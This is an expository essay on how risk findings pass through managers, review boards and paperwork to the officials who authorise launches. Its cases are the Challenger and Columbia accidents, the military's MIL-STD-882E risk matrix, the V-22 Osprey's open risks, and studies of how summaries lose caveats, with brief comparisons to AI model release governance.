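# How technical risk judgements reach senior launch decisions in high-consequence systems

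## The people and documents between a risk finding and a launch

In organisations that operate rockets, weapons, nuclear forces or the most capable AI models, the people who assess a system's risks usually do not decide whether to use it. Specialists test the system and judge what could go wrong. A few senior people then make the launch decision, which authorises the system to be flown, fielded, fired or released and exposes others to its risks. These senior people learn most of what they know about the risks through the managers, review boards and extensive paperwork between them and the specialists.

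Much of the evidence on how risk findings reach launch decisions comes from two accidents. The Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after lift-off on 28 January 1986, and the Shuttle Columbia broke up while returning to Earth in February 2003. Each accident killed seven people. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that the officials who approved the 1986 flight did not know that the contractor's engineers had opposed it, and thought it "highly unlikely" that they would have launched had they known all the facts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) described a flight readiness process that had again missed the danger signals. AI developers face a version of the same problem. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) warns that managers at each level have reasons to pass on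 good news, so those at the top may see only a small fraction of the information relevant to a risk decision.

### One finding on its way up

In an illustrative case with invented numbers, engineers chill 40 fuel valves for a rocket's upper stage to the temperature they expect in flight, then command each valve to close. Two close late. A late closure in flight could cause a pressure surge that splits a fuel line.

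The valve engineers are the assessors here, meaning they work with the evidence and first state the risk. They write ten pages interpreting the raw test data. In the tests, 5% of the valves closed late, but with only 40 valves the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6% to 17% (95% confidence interval). All 40 valves came from one production batch, and the flight valves come from another. A heater should solve the problem, but nobody has yet run the heater and valve together in a vacuum.

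Their manager receives this report along with many others. The manager adds things the valve engineers may not know, such as how the problem ranks against others in the stage and whether a second valve further down the line would limit the damage. In a half-page summary, the manager then reports to the next level that cold valves closed late in 5% of tests, a heater is going in, and the remaining risk is low once the combined test is complete. The summary no longer includes the sample size or the batch.

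A review board of senior engineers from several disciplines sees the half page as a slide and spends ten minutes on it. The board asks questions from outside the valve specialty, such as whether the heater draws power that something else needs, and closes the item on condition that the engineers finish the combined test. Staff then compile a briefing for the authorising official, the person or body whose approval lets the launch go ahead. One of the briefing's forty lines covers the valves: "Upper-stage valves: cold response issue closed, heater installed." The official also considers factors that affect the whole mission, including the consequences of a delay, and signs.

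Nobody lied, and the manager and the board both added something that the ten-page valve report lacked. An official who read only that report would decide worse in some respects. But the line in the briefing would be the same whether cold valves stick one time in 160 or one time in six, and the official cannot tell from it whether anyone ever ran the combined test.

The Presidential Commission described four levels in NASA's 1986 launch-readiness chain. At Level IV, contractors certified in writing that their hardware was ready. Project managers at NASA's field centres, at Level III, endorsed those certificates. The endorsements went to the programme manager at the Johnson Space Center, at Level II. The Associate Administrator for Space Flight, at Level I, chaired the final Flight Readiness Review about two weeks before launch. The Level I official therefore mostly saw other people's statements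 that they were satisfied.

### Accepting a risk, and the power to refuse

Residual risk is the risk that remains after all planned safeguards are in place. In the valve case, it is the danger that remains with the heater running. Campos and colleagues want AI developers to keep a register listing each risk's level before mitigation, its residual level and a named owner. Risk acceptance is a recorded decision by a named person to proceed with a stated residual risk. The word "closed" in the valve briefing does not meet this definition, because the official cannot learn from it how much risk remains or who accepted it.

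A formal decision about a risk can also fail to reach the official who authorises the launch. In 1985, after a seal in one of the Shuttle's booster rockets had eroded in flight, NASA placed a launch constraint on later missions, which required someone to resolve the problem or formally waive the constraint before each flight. The booster project manager, Lawrence Mulloy, imposed the constraint and then waived it six times in a row before Challenger's last flight. Neither the Level I nor the Level II official knew of the constraint or the waivers. Whether a risk must be accepted at a higher level depends on how the organisation scores it.

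Independent review means an assessment by people who do not answer to the launch programme. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board pointed to the Aerospace Corporation, a federally funded research centre whose staff examine Air Force launch vehicles from design onwards. They then send the Air Force a formal letter confirming that they have verified the vehicle as ready. At NASA, by contrast, the Board found a safety official whose job included independently assessing his own activities.

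Reviewers differ in their power to stop a decision. The official making the decision can proceed over an adviser's objection. If the rules require a reviewer's concurrence, the reviewer can stop the decision at that level by refusing to sign, but a higher authority may overrule the refusal. A veto is a refusal that no one in the chain can override.

NASA's rules show how easily a required concurrence can be mistaken for a veto. NASA's (2024) requirements for space flight programmes separate the "Programmatic Authorities", who run the missions, from the "Institutional Authorities", who include engineering, safety and medical staff. Under the older rules in NASA's *Waiver FAQs*, which date from 2008 or earlier, some decisions required concurrence, and a direction from the engineering, safety or medical side about its own requirements was binding on the programme. But the programme could ask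 for a review at a higher level, and according to NASA's *General FAQs* from the same period, a disagreement could go up both hierarchies to the NASA Administrator, who made the decision and was not bound by the direction.

Actual power can also exceed formal authority. The evening before Challenger's launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, recommended against flying with the seals colder than 53 degrees Fahrenheit (about 12 °C). George Hardy, a senior engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, said that the recommendation appalled him but that he would not recommend launching over the contractor's objection. Thiokol therefore had an effective veto, at least with Hardy, until its managers withdrew the recommendation after about half an hour of private discussion.

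Campos and colleagues propose a different arrangement for AI companies, in which a chief risk officer advises and challenges the managers who make risk decisions but makes none of those decisions. The power to stop development comes mainly from a rule, agreed in advance, that if a model reaches a set level of dangerous ability and the matching safeguards are not good enough, development halts until they are. How well this rule works depends on who may change it and who judges whether the safeguards are good enough.

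### Four things called a launch

In what follows, "launch" covers four rather different decisions: a spacecraft lifts off, a military service fields a weapon system (gives it to its forces for use), a national leader orders a nuclear response to a reported attack, or a company releases an AI model. The comparison below is approximate, and individual cases will differ.

| Launch | Time to decide | Way back afterwards | Who bears the harm |
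|---|---|---|---|
| Spacecraft flight | Weeks of planned reviews, then a final day or so | Very little after ignition | The crew, and people under the flight path |
| Fielded weapon system | Months or years | The service can restrict or withdraw it, at a cost | The troops who use it, and people nearby |
| Nuclear response | Minutes | None once missiles have left | Whole populations |
| AI model release | Days to months, largely at the developer's choice | The developer can withdraw a hosted model, but not copies of published weights | Users, and third parties anywhere |

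A risk raised late can get far less time than the scheduled reviews allow. For Challenger's last flight, Thiokol signed its readiness certificate on 9 January, the Level I review followed on the 15th, and the last scheduled meeting took place on the 25th. The critical problem came up at about 2:30 in the afternoon of the 27th, when Thiokol engineers in Utah met to discuss a forecast of severe cold at the launch site. Lift-off was due at 9:38 the next morning. The review process had taken weeks, but only about nineteen hours remained to consider this risk, most of them at night.

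The consequences of refusing also vary. NASA had already called off the launch on the 27th because of crosswinds, and lost a day. A service that holds back a weapon may leave its troops with something worse, and a leader who wrongly dismisses a nuclear warning may lose the forces that were supposed to deter the attack. "When in doubt, don't" is a sensible default for a rocket on the pad, but it's much less obviously right for a nuclear response.

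AI releases fit the common definition least well. Campos and colleagues point out that an AI system could in principle cause harm while its developer is still training it, whereas an aircraft's risks begin when it flies. A decision to train a model, or to let staff use it internally, may therefore expose outsiders to risk before any release meeting. Campos and colleagues also propose doing most of the risk work before the final training run, partly to keep it away from the pressure of a release date.

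### Why officials work from summaries

Officials cannot read all the evidence themselves. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board counted 5,396 hazards on the Shuttle's Critical Items List, the register of components whose failure mattered most. Of these, 4,222 were in the category in which a failure would destroy the vehicle and kill the crew, and 3,233 of those had waivers because NASA could not redesign or replace the part. At an assumed ten minutes each, reading the waivers alone would take about 540 hours, or more than thirteen working weeks. To understand much of what they read, officials would also need to be competent in materials, propulsion, software and a dozen other fields.

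Somebody has to select and combine the separate risk entries, and the Board found that nobody at NASA fully did this. No office or person in programme management was responsible for an integrated assessment of risk above the subsystem level. Officials had access to thousands of entries but no reliable account of the overall risk.

Senior managers also depended on people below them to decide what was worth raising. Around midday on 27 January 1986, after the crosswind delay, NASA asked everyone involved to name any constraint on launching the next day, and nobody named the boosters. At the 2 p.m. meeting, managers asked the team to call if a problem came up, and half an hour later one came up in Utah.

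### Lost, changed or overruled

What happened to that problem over the next nineteen hours shows both ways a chain can fail, and a third outcome that people often confuse with them.

A risk judgement may never reach the authorising official. Judson Lovingood, the deputy manager of Marshall's Shuttle office, heard Thiokol's concern in a first telephone conference and recommended alerting Arnold Aldrich, the Level II programme manager. Lovingood's superior, Stanley Reinartz, testified that he decided not to alert him. Near midnight Reinartz and Mulloy telephoned Aldrich. They discussed the weather in the area where ships would recover the spent boosters and the danger of losing the parachutes, but did not mention the seals. Mulloy told the Presidential Commission that this was because the issue belonged to Level III, broke no written launch criterion and had been resolved. Aldrich and Jesse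 Moore, the Level I official, testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections.

Mulloy was applying a rule about what he had to report, and on his reading it let him stay silent. A risk finding can also be lost without anyone making such a deliberate decision. In October 2002 a large piece of insulating foam broke off a Shuttle's fuel tank and hit one of the boosters. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the next flight's readiness review explained the strike away by repeating earlier assessments, and that the review for Columbia's last flight did not discuss it.

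A risk judgement can also change on its way to senior managers. At about five in the morning on launch day, Reinartz and Mulloy told William Lucas, the director of Marshall, about the previous evening's discussion with Thiokol. Thiokol's engineers had presented some fourteen charts, and the argument had lasted more than two hours. Lucas testified that he heard of a concern which the two sides had discussed thoroughly and resolved, with everyone in agreement. He learned that some people at Thiokol had at first opposed a launch below 53 degrees, but not that nearly all the engineers had. He said he would have objected had he known. Lucas was outside the formal line of approval, and he was testifying after the accident, when he had strong reason to believe he would have objected. Even so, what he says he heard differs greatly from what the engineers argued.

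Listeners can also change a message by how they interpret it. Lovingood took the first conference as a recommendation to delay, while Reinartz, on the same call, heard only questions that needed looking into. Changes can build up over years too. The Presidential Commission found that as the booster joint's problems grew in number and severity, NASA minimised them in management briefings and reports.

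The official may also receive the judgement intact and decide against it. The specialist has then been overruled, but the chain has worked, whether or not the decision was right. The closest example from that night is the private discussion inside Thiokol. Two of the engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, argued their case to the managers in person, with a sketch and with photographs of soot that had leaked past the seals on earlier flights. Four managers then settled on a recommendation to launch. Boisjoly told the commission that he had had his say, and that he would never deny managers the right to make a decision based on an engineer's input. The managers knew what their engineers thought, though how freely they chose is open to argument. One of them, Robert Lund, testified that they had slipped into trying to prove that the motor would fail.

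The same judgement was overruled in Utah, reached Lucas in altered form and never reached Aldrich or Moore. These failures need different remedies. A stricter rule about what must be reported upward, or a second reporting route to senior managers, might have got the judgement to Aldrich. Sending the engineers' charts along with the verdict might have shown Lucas the original judgement. Neither would have helped with the four managers at Thiokol, who had seen the charts. In their case, the useful questions are whether they had the authority to accept that risk on the crew's behalf and whether they recorded their reasons.

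An official can reasonably be said to have overruled a specialist only if, just before signing, the official could have stated the specialist's judgement in terms the specialist would recognise. The official in the valve example could not have done this, and so did not overrule anyone by signing.

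## Scoring a risk and deciding who may accept it

Whether a senior official hears of a risk often depends on the score given to it by someone much more junior. In the US military, MIL-STD-882E sets out how to turn a finding into a risk level, and a separate instruction specifies how senior a person must be to accept each level.

MIL-STD-882E is the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012) standard. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023), lists the amendment of 27 September 2023 as the current version. Two of the department's engineering officials, DeLuca and Vega (2024), say in *MIL-STD-882E* that the amendment supported a Pentagon plan to reduce harm to civilians. The scoring tables below follow the 2012 text.

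### From a hazard to a risk level

The standard defines a hazard as a condition that could lead to an accident, and calls the accident a mishap. Risk combines the severity of the mishap with the probability that it will happen. Suppose the rocket with the slow valves is military. The hazard is a valve that closes late when cold, and the mishap is a split fuel line and the loss of the rocket. The assessor scores the mishap, so the share of valves that closed late in the tests is only one of the things that determine the probability.

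The assessor first picks a severity class. Meeting any one criterion is enough.

| Severity class | Harm to people | Financial loss | Environmental damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | $10 million or more | Significant, irreversible |
| 2 Critical | Permanent partial disability, or at least three people in hospital | $1 million to $10 million | Significant, reversible |
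| 3 Marginal | At least one lost work day | $100,000 to $1 million | Moderate, reversible |
| 4 Negligible | Injury without a lost work day | Under $100,000 | Minimal |

The top severity class has no upper limit, so a hazard that could kill one mechanic scores 1, the same as a hazard that could kill everyone aboard a transport aircraft.

The assessor then picks a probability level from A to F. Each level has a description in words, such as "unlikely, but possible to occur in the life of an item" for level D. Under the standard, representative data on how often a mishap occurs are generally preferable to these descriptions, which assessors use when no such data are available. An appendix gives numerical bands as guidance, but a programme may use other numbers if it documents them. The matrix then converts each combination of severity and probability into a risk level.

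| Probability of the mishap | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Frequent: 0.1 or more | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| B Probable: 0.01 up to 0.1 | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| C Occasional: 0.001 up to 0.01 | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| D Remote: 0.000001 up to 0.001 | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| E Improbable: below 0.000001 | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

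Level F, "Eliminated", is for hazards that no longer exist. Training, warnings and protective equipment can never justify it.

In the valve example, again with invented numbers, the valve closed late in 5% of tests. If the engineers judge that one late closure in a hundred would split the line, the chance of losing the rocket this way is 0.05 × 0.01, or 0.0005 per flight, which is Remote. The rocket costs more than $10 million, so the severity is Catastrophic. The risk is therefore coded 1D, and its level is Serious.

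But at 17%, the top of the plausible range, the chance of losing the rocket is 0.0017, which is classed as Occasional and makes the risk level High. The team therefore cannot tell from the tests which level is right. They will still enter a single code in the hazard tracking system, the database where the standard requires programmes to log each hazard, its risk assessments, the fixes and the acceptance decisions. The standard does not require them to log a range for the probability.

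The standard ranks fixes by how well they tend to work. Designing the hazard out comes first, followed by engineered features such as a heater, then warning devices, and finally procedures, training and protective equipment. Engineers must verify that the chosen fix is in place and works. Someone must then accept any remaining risk before the system exposes people, equipment or the environment to it.

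The standard treats software differently because its drafters thought software failure probabilities were too hard to estimate and impossible to derive from historical data. Assessors instead combine the severity class with the software's degree of control over the hardware to determine how much analysis and testing it needs. If a programme skips that work on the most critical software, it must record a High risk under the standard. The programme manager must then either fund the work or seek formal acceptance of the risk. Missing evidence therefore raises the risk level for software, whereas for the valve it only widened a range that nobody had to report. AI developers also lack failure rates, and mostly rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger set safeguards or a higher-level decision.

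### Whose signature each level needs

The authority to accept comes from the Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.88* (2020), an instruction on engineering defence systems.

| Risk level | Who may accept it | Must the users' representative agree first? |
|---|---|---|
| High | The component acquisition executive, the top acquisition official of a service or agency, or the defence acquisition executive above | Yes |
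| Serious | An official at the level of program executive officer, who oversees a group of programmes | Yes |
| Medium | The programme manager | No |
| Low | The programme manager | No |

An older U.S. Navy instruction assigns the authority to accept High risks to an Assistant Secretary. The users' representative comes from the command that represents the system's future operators, and must hold a rank equivalent to that of the person accepting the risk. When several services share a programme, the lead service has the authority to accept risks.

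The risk level also affects who hears about a risk. Programme reviews and fielding decisions must cover the status of every Serious and High risk, but the instruction doesn't require this for Medium risks. A programme manager can therefore accept a Medium risk of a fatal accident without the users' agreement, and the official who decides to field the system may never learn of it.

The division of authority for accepting risk has been stable for at least a decade. A briefing from the National Defense Industrial Association (NDIA, 2015) quotes the same division from the January 2015 instruction. In September 2026, *DoW Issuances*, the renamed Department of War's official list of instructions, still showed the 2020 text without amendment.

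The officials at the second level are changing, though. Lopez's *Acquisition reform means a focus on Warfighter success* (2026) reports that the department's secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced in November 2025 that portfolio acquisition executives would replace the program executive offices. AFACPO's *Transition from Program Executive Officers (PEOs) to Portfolio Acquisition Executives (PAEs)* (2026), a notice for Air Force acquisition staff, dates the change there to 4 July 2026. Presumably these executives now accept Serious risks. They will also control more of the people who assess those risks. According to the U.S. Navy's *Navy Advances Acquisition Reform Strategy* (2026), about 70% of the associated technical, contracting and sustainment functions will move from the separate systems commands into the new organisations.

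Risk labels can also differ between organisations. The U.S. Air Force's *DAFI 91-202 AFMCSUP AEDCSUP*, which sets local rules for the Arnold Engineering Development Complex, a test centre, renames the standard's Serious level "Medium". An official who reads "Medium" on a briefing slide therefore needs to know which organisation's matrix produced it.

### How much one cell can hide

The Remote band runs from one in a million to one in a thousand, a factor of a thousand, while the two bands above it each cover a factor of ten. According to NDIA slides on an earlier edition, the committee that set the numbers had too few levels to continue in steps of ten, so it made this band wider. The one-in-a-million figure came from munitions work, where it had seemed too small to reach.

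Two hypothetical hazards could each destroy an aircraft, one with a probability of 0.000002 over the aircraft's life and the other with a probability of 0.0009. Both are Catastrophic (1) and Remote (D), and therefore Serious, though the second is 450 times more likely. In an illustrative fleet of 400 aircraft, the chance of losing at least one is about 0.08% from the first hazard and about 30% from the second. An official who sees only "Serious, 1D" can't tell which of these risks they are being asked to accept.

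Suppose an aircraft has ten such hazards at 0.0009 each, and each is submitted separately as Serious. If they are independent, the chance that at least one of them destroys a given aircraft is 1 − (1 − 0.0009)¹⁰, or about 0.9%. Scored as a single hazard, that probability would be Occasional and the risk High, so the component acquisition executive would have to sign. Instead, a program executive officer signs ten times, perhaps over several years, and nobody accepts the combined risk of 0.9%. Across the 400 aircraft, that is between three and four expected losses.

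Whether the hazards are independent matters little here. Their combined probability cannot exceed the sum of the ten probabilities, which is also 0.9%. It is lower if the hazards tend to occur together, but it falls below the High boundary only if they almost always do.

The same arithmetic works in reverse when a team splits a hazard. The standard's definition of a hazard doesn't fix how finely to divide one, so a team that splits one High hazard into ten separate causes may end up with ten Serious ones. The split may be sensible engineering, since the ten causes may need ten different fixes, but it still lets a less senior official accept the risk.

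The choice of exposure can matter even more. The appendix allows a programme to state probabilities per flight hour, per missile firing, per year or over the life of one item. A fatal failure might have a probability of 0.0000005 per flight hour. The table classes this as Improbable, so the risk is Medium and the programme manager may accept it. Over an aircraft life of 10,000 hours, the same failure has a probability of about 0.5%, which is Occasional. The risk is then High, and the decision to accept it belongs to an official two levels above the programme manager.

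### The pull of the boundary

A programme manager has reasons to prefer a Medium score to a Serious one. A Medium risk doesn't require a senior signature or the users' agreement, and it need not be discussed at the fielding review. Under the 2020 instruction, the lead systems engineer who assesses the risks works for the programme manager.

For a catastrophic hazard, the boundary between Serious and Medium is a probability of one in a million, and testing can rarely show which side a hazard falls on. To be 95% confident that a failure happens less than once in a million trials, engineers would need about three million trials without a failure. The score therefore rests on judgement, and an honest engineer could defend either answer. If Serious scores are questioned harder than Medium ones, that alone can make scores drift downwards, even when nobody lies.

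It is much harder to say how often this happens in defence programmes. A cluster of estimates just below the boundaries would suggest it, but many hazard records contain only a letter, without the numerical estimate needed to check.

### Cox's proof, and what it leaves standing

Louis Anthony Cox, an American risk analyst, gave the best-known mathematical criticism of these tables in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). He treated risk as probability multiplied by severity and asked what a matrix must look like to meet three modest conditions. Every hazard in the top level should carry more risk than every hazard in the bottom level. A slight increase in probability and severity should not move a hazard straight from the bottom level to the top. Roughly speaking, cells that cover similar amounts of risk should get the same level.

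Cox proved that these conditions leave the designer little freedom. Every cell in the lowest-probability row and the lowest-severity column must get the bottom level, and no cell in the next row or column may get the top one. The lowest row includes probabilities close to zero, so even its most severe cell contains hazards with almost no risk. A matrix that obeys the conditions therefore gives many hazards the same rating, and one that separates them more finely will rank some of them wrongly. Cox found that typical matrices could correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. He also showed that the ratings can be worse than random when the worst hazards are also the rarest, as they tend to be for aircraft and rockets.

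Judged by the standard's own money bands, the military matrix meets the first condition, because every High risk has an expected loss of at least $10,000 (a $10 million loss at a probability of 0.001, for example) and every Low risk has one below $1,000. The middle levels are much less orderly. A $10 million loss at a probability of 0.000002 is Serious, with an expected loss of $20. A $9 million loss at 0.0009 is only Medium, with an expected loss of $8,100. A more junior official can therefore accept the Medium risk, even though its expected loss is about 400 times larger.

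Defenders of matrices have decent replies. They argue that the ranking partly reflects a choice. Many people would rather spend effort on a remote chance of deaths than on a likelier chance of an expensive repair, and multiplying probability by cost ignores that preference. They also argue that most hazards have no reliable numbers behind them, so the realistic alternative to a rough verbal rating is often a made-up number. Their third reply, which seems the strongest, is that people mainly use the matrix to decide who should look at a risk. As with hospital triage, this doesn't require ranking every pair correctly.

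Cox's argument is much weaker against a matrix used only to decide which official may accept a risk. It remains strong when the risk level is also most of what that official learns, because the official then has to rely on a label such as "Serious" to judge the size of the risk. None of the replies addresses how accepted risks add up, which matters because an aircraft's crew flies with all of them at once, whereas a triage desk can treat patients one at a time.

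### The V-22 Osprey

The V-22 Osprey takes off like a helicopter and tilts its rotors forward to fly like an aeroplane. The Marine Corps, Navy and Air Force fly it under a joint programme office. Four fatal accidents since 2022 have killed 20 service members. Two reviews came out in December 2025, one by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, and one by the Naval Air Systems Command (NAVAIR), the Navy's aviation engineering organisation.

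GAO's *Osprey Aircraft* (2025) counted 45 closed risk assessments and 34 that the programme and the services had not fully resolved. Six of the 34 covered general hazards of military flying, such as bird strikes, which the programme had accepted for the life of the aircraft. The other 28 were Serious or Medium risks in the Osprey itself. Their median age was about nine years, and 17 had been unresolved for six to 14 years. GAO's summary does not separate the two levels. AllMind, an automated news service, reports eight Serious risks with a median age of ten years, which is plausible but needs checking against GAO's full tables.

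GAO's summary does not record who accepted these risks or whether the users' representatives agreed. Under the ladder, an official at program executive level should have signed for the Serious risks and the programme manager for the Medium ones. The oldest assessments predate the 2015 instruction, so for those even this is an inference.

Someone may accept a risk so that the aircraft can keep flying until a fix arrives, but the fix may take ten years. GAO found that, on the Osprey, the services had not settled who was responsible for making sure that known risks were dealt with, even though the rules specify precisely who may accept a risk.

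Programme officials told GAO that the reasons for the delays included expensive long-term engineering work and difficulty setting priorities across three services with fleets of different sizes. These reasons concern money and coordination, and GAO does not suggest in its summary that anyone skewed the scores. The Osprey case is therefore weak evidence for the boundary problem, but much stronger evidence that accepted risks can accumulate.

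NAVAIR's review found that the aircraft's "cumulative risk posture" had been growing since the services first fielded it (quoted in Newsday). It also found that the programme office had not promptly carried out fixes for existing risks. The review began in September 2023, according to GAO testimony to a House committee, and took more than two years to reach the public. Defense One (2025) reported that gearbox improvements would continue until 2034 and that the three services differed in how much risk they would tolerate. In a joint programme, one lead service accepts the risks, so crews in the other two may fly under a decision that their own commanders would have made differently.

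The Osprey's gearbox shows the possible consequences of such a delay. In November 2023 an Air Force Osprey crashed near Yakushima, Japan, after a catastrophic gearbox failure, killing all eight people aboard. The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, reported that the likely cause was a crack that started at an inclusion, a flaw in the metal of a gear. It also reported, based on unpublished risk assessments, that NAVAIR had known of the danger from inclusions for more than a decade. If so, the danger had been recorded and scored long before the crash.

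Ground News' *Navy Ignored Osprey Safety Risks for Decade, Report Says*, an aggregator's summary of press coverage, describes a defect that dated from 2006 but had no formal risk assessment until March 2024. This may be a different flaw from the one in the first account. If the summary is right, nobody could have properly accepted the risk for about 18 years, because nobody had scored it.

*Putting the Osprey in the Dock* (2025), an opinion piece by the defence website SLDinfo, disputes GAO's account. It argues that the Marine version's mishap rate is close to the Marine Corps average, and that GAO separates faults in the aircraft too sharply from problems such as overstretched maintainers and limited training time. GAO found that the Osprey's serious accident rates from 2015 to 2024 were generally higher than those of other Navy department and Air Force aircraft. The eighteen serious accidents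 in 2023 and 2024 are too few to show what any particular open risk contributed.

SLDinfo's second and more relevant objection is that maintenance backlogs and insufficient training make many hazards more likely at once, yet have no cell of their own in the matrix. GAO similarly criticised the programme for not identifying actions to deal with such problems, and recommended that it rank them together with the technical risks.

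### Numbers, totals and expiry dates

The easiest improvement would be to give the official the estimate with its range. "About 1 in 2,000, possibly as high as 1 in 600" fits on the same line of a briefing as "Serious". The valve team has already worked out its range, from which the official could see that the score might belong one level higher. Where a number rests only on judgement, the assessor can note that in the entry. If the top of the range determined who signs, assessors would also have less reason to adjust estimates near a boundary, since moving the central estimate slightly would no longer get them a junior signature. Senior officials would have more work and would see the least-studied hazards most often, but those hazards are probably where their attention should go.

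Adding up the risks of separate hazards is harder. A programme could add the probabilities of its accepted catastrophic hazards and require a signature from whoever may accept a single risk of that size. If the individual estimates are right, the total is an upper limit on the combined probability, which is good enough for choosing who signs. This does not work where records give only letter categories instead of numbers. Thirty hazards marked "Remote" could add up to anything from 0.00003 to 0.03, which ranges from Serious to High. The total would also omit hazards that nobody has identified. Someone would have to be responsible for it, and nobody at NASA was before the Columbia accident.

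*A System Theoretic Approach to Risk Analysis* (2021), a thesis from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, keeps a risk matrix but replaces probability with a measure of how effective the safeguards are. Analysts look for control actions that would be unsafe and work out how each could lead to a loss. The method suits new systems and software, which have no failure history. But it does little to help estimate the total risk to an aircraft, because scores for safeguards can't be added into a probability of losing it.

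Expiry dates address the Osprey's most obvious problem. The 2012 standard requires a new acceptance when evidence changes the assessed risk, but not when time has merely passed. The Arnold test centre reviews its High risks every year and after modifications. Under a yearly expiry rule, a nine-year-old Serious risk on the Osprey would have needed a new signature about eight times, probably from several different officials, each of whom would have had to ask why the fix was still missing.

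But renewals can become routine, as Mulloy's six waivers for the Shuttle's booster seals did. Sending every second or third renewal one level higher would guard against this, because the same person could not keep signing indefinitely. It would also have sent a booster seal waiver to Mulloy's superiors before Challenger's last flight.

Some of this may become part of the rules. A Defense Department working group had identified 62 gaps in MIL-STD-882E by October 2024, and DeLuca and Vega described a possible new edition, 882F. The department agreed with all five of GAO's recommendations on the Osprey, including one for clear responsibility and periodic reviews of known risks, but GAO still listed all five as open in July 2026.

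## What is lost when a judgement is summarised and passed on

An assessor who enters "Serious, 1D" in a hazard record passes on a conclusion without the evidence for it. *Organizations* (March and Simon, 1993; first published 1958) calls this uncertainty absorption, which happens when someone draws inferences from a body of evidence and communicates only the inferences. The next person can't check the reasoning and has to judge the conclusion mainly by how much they trust the sender. The people who write the summaries therefore have a good deal of influence, though they usually rank well below the official who signs.

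Officials need summaries, but details left out of them are hard to recover. After the manager in the valve example left out that all 40 test valves came from one batch, nobody higher up had any reason to ask about batches.

### Two relay calculations

A report can lose most of its caveats through repeated summarising, even if nobody is obviously careless. For example, if each person who summarises it keeps 80% of the caveats they received, about 33% (0.8⁵) remain after five summaries.

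A yes-or-no judgement such as "safe to fly" contains less detail to lose, but someone can still reverse it by mistake. Suppose each of six people has a 5% chance of passing on the opposite of what they heard. The final version is wrong if an odd number of them do so, because a second reversal undoes the first. For an error rate p and n steps, the chance that the final version is wrong is (1 − (1 − 2p)ⁿ) / 2, or 23% in this example. As the chain gets longer, this chance approaches 50%, which would make the message no more reliable than a coin toss.

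Both calculations assume that the error rate is the same at every step, that one person's mistake doesn't depend on another's, and that nobody goes back to the original. The formula for reversals also assumes that "unsafe" turns into "safe" as often as "safe" turns into "unsafe". Real chains break all of these assumptions to some extent.

The first assumption matters because people drop some caveats more readily than others. Suppose half the caveats are striking and always survive, while each of the dull ones has a 60% chance of surviving each summary. The first summary still keeps 80% of the caveats on average. After five summaries, 54% remain instead of 33%, but nearly all of those are striking. The total loss is smaller, but it falls on caveats that look dull and may matter most, such as a batch number.

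An official who talks to the assessor directly replaces the chain with one step. On the same assumptions, the official hears 80% of the caveats and gets the yes-or-no judgement wrong 5% of the time. Using both routes is better still. If their errors are independent, the two versions will disagree about 26% of the time, in which case the official knows to look further, and both will be wrong only about 1% of the time. No official could do this for thousands of items, but an official could pick a few and call their assessors, which would also give some idea of how much the chain usually loses.

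### A chain of conversations about triclosan

The 80% figure is close to one experimental result. Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015), in *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, ran 15 chains of seven to twelve people and analysed up to the first ten in each. The first person spent 18 minutes reading six media articles about triclosan, a controversial antibacterial agent. They then discussed it with the second person, who discussed it with the third, and so on, with no time limit. The researchers transcribed the conversations and tracked 61 pieces of information through them.

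In the chain described in most detail, the first conversation contained 30 pieces of information. Thirteen of these reached the second conversation and three reached the last, all distorted. People along the way added seven new pieces, two of which lasted to the end. Across all the chains, losses were heaviest at the first two positions and then settled at about 20% per step.

The chains also kept different information. On average, 53% of the information in one chain was missing from another at the first position, and 87% was missing by the tenth. One chain came to focus on Greenpeace protests and another on breastfeeding. If something similar happens inside organisations, two officials who hear about the same hazard through different managers may worry about different problems without realising it.

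People passed on the overall tone better than the facts. Moussaïd and colleagues counted the sentences that made triclosan sound dangerous (negative) or safe (positive). Both kinds became rarer along the chain, but on the fitted curves about 24% of the negative sentences remained at the tenth position, compared with 11% of the positive ones. People who saw more danger in triclosan tended to leave out the reassuring points, though the correlation was weak (0.25). Listeners then shifted their own opinions towards the tone of what they heard (correlation 0.55).

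It would be easy to conclude that chains exaggerate risk, but I don't think that's the right lesson.

The researchers also built a simulation in which each person shifts the message towards their own opinion, and the message also changes that opinion. A neutral message becomes alarming among worried people and reassuring among unworried ones, and after it has been passed on enough times, the original has almost no effect on what anyone believes. The participants in the experiment were already fairly worried about chemicals in food and cosmetics, so the message became more alarming. Among managers who have seen many safe flights, it should become more reassuring.

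The participants were strangers talking from memory about something none of them knew well, and they were paid a flat 15 euros. Engineers with charts in front of them would surely lose less at each step. A later experiment of the same kind found that showing people the original information again did little to reduce the bias. If that also holds for officials, they should probably read the evidence before the summary.

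### Probability words

A judgement can also change even when it is passed on word for word, because writer and reader can attach different odds to the same words. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Sherman Kent, who led the CIA's work on national intelligence estimates, recalled a March 1951 estimate that called an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's satellite states "a serious possibility". A few days later, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him what odds he had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The chairman was startled, because he and his staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

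Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20-to-80 to 80-to-20. This bothered him at least as much as the misunderstanding with the State Department. About twenty specialists had worked on the draft, and the board had agreed on a phrase without agreeing on how likely the attack was. Members of a review board who unanimously call a risk "low" may likewise disagree about how likely it is.

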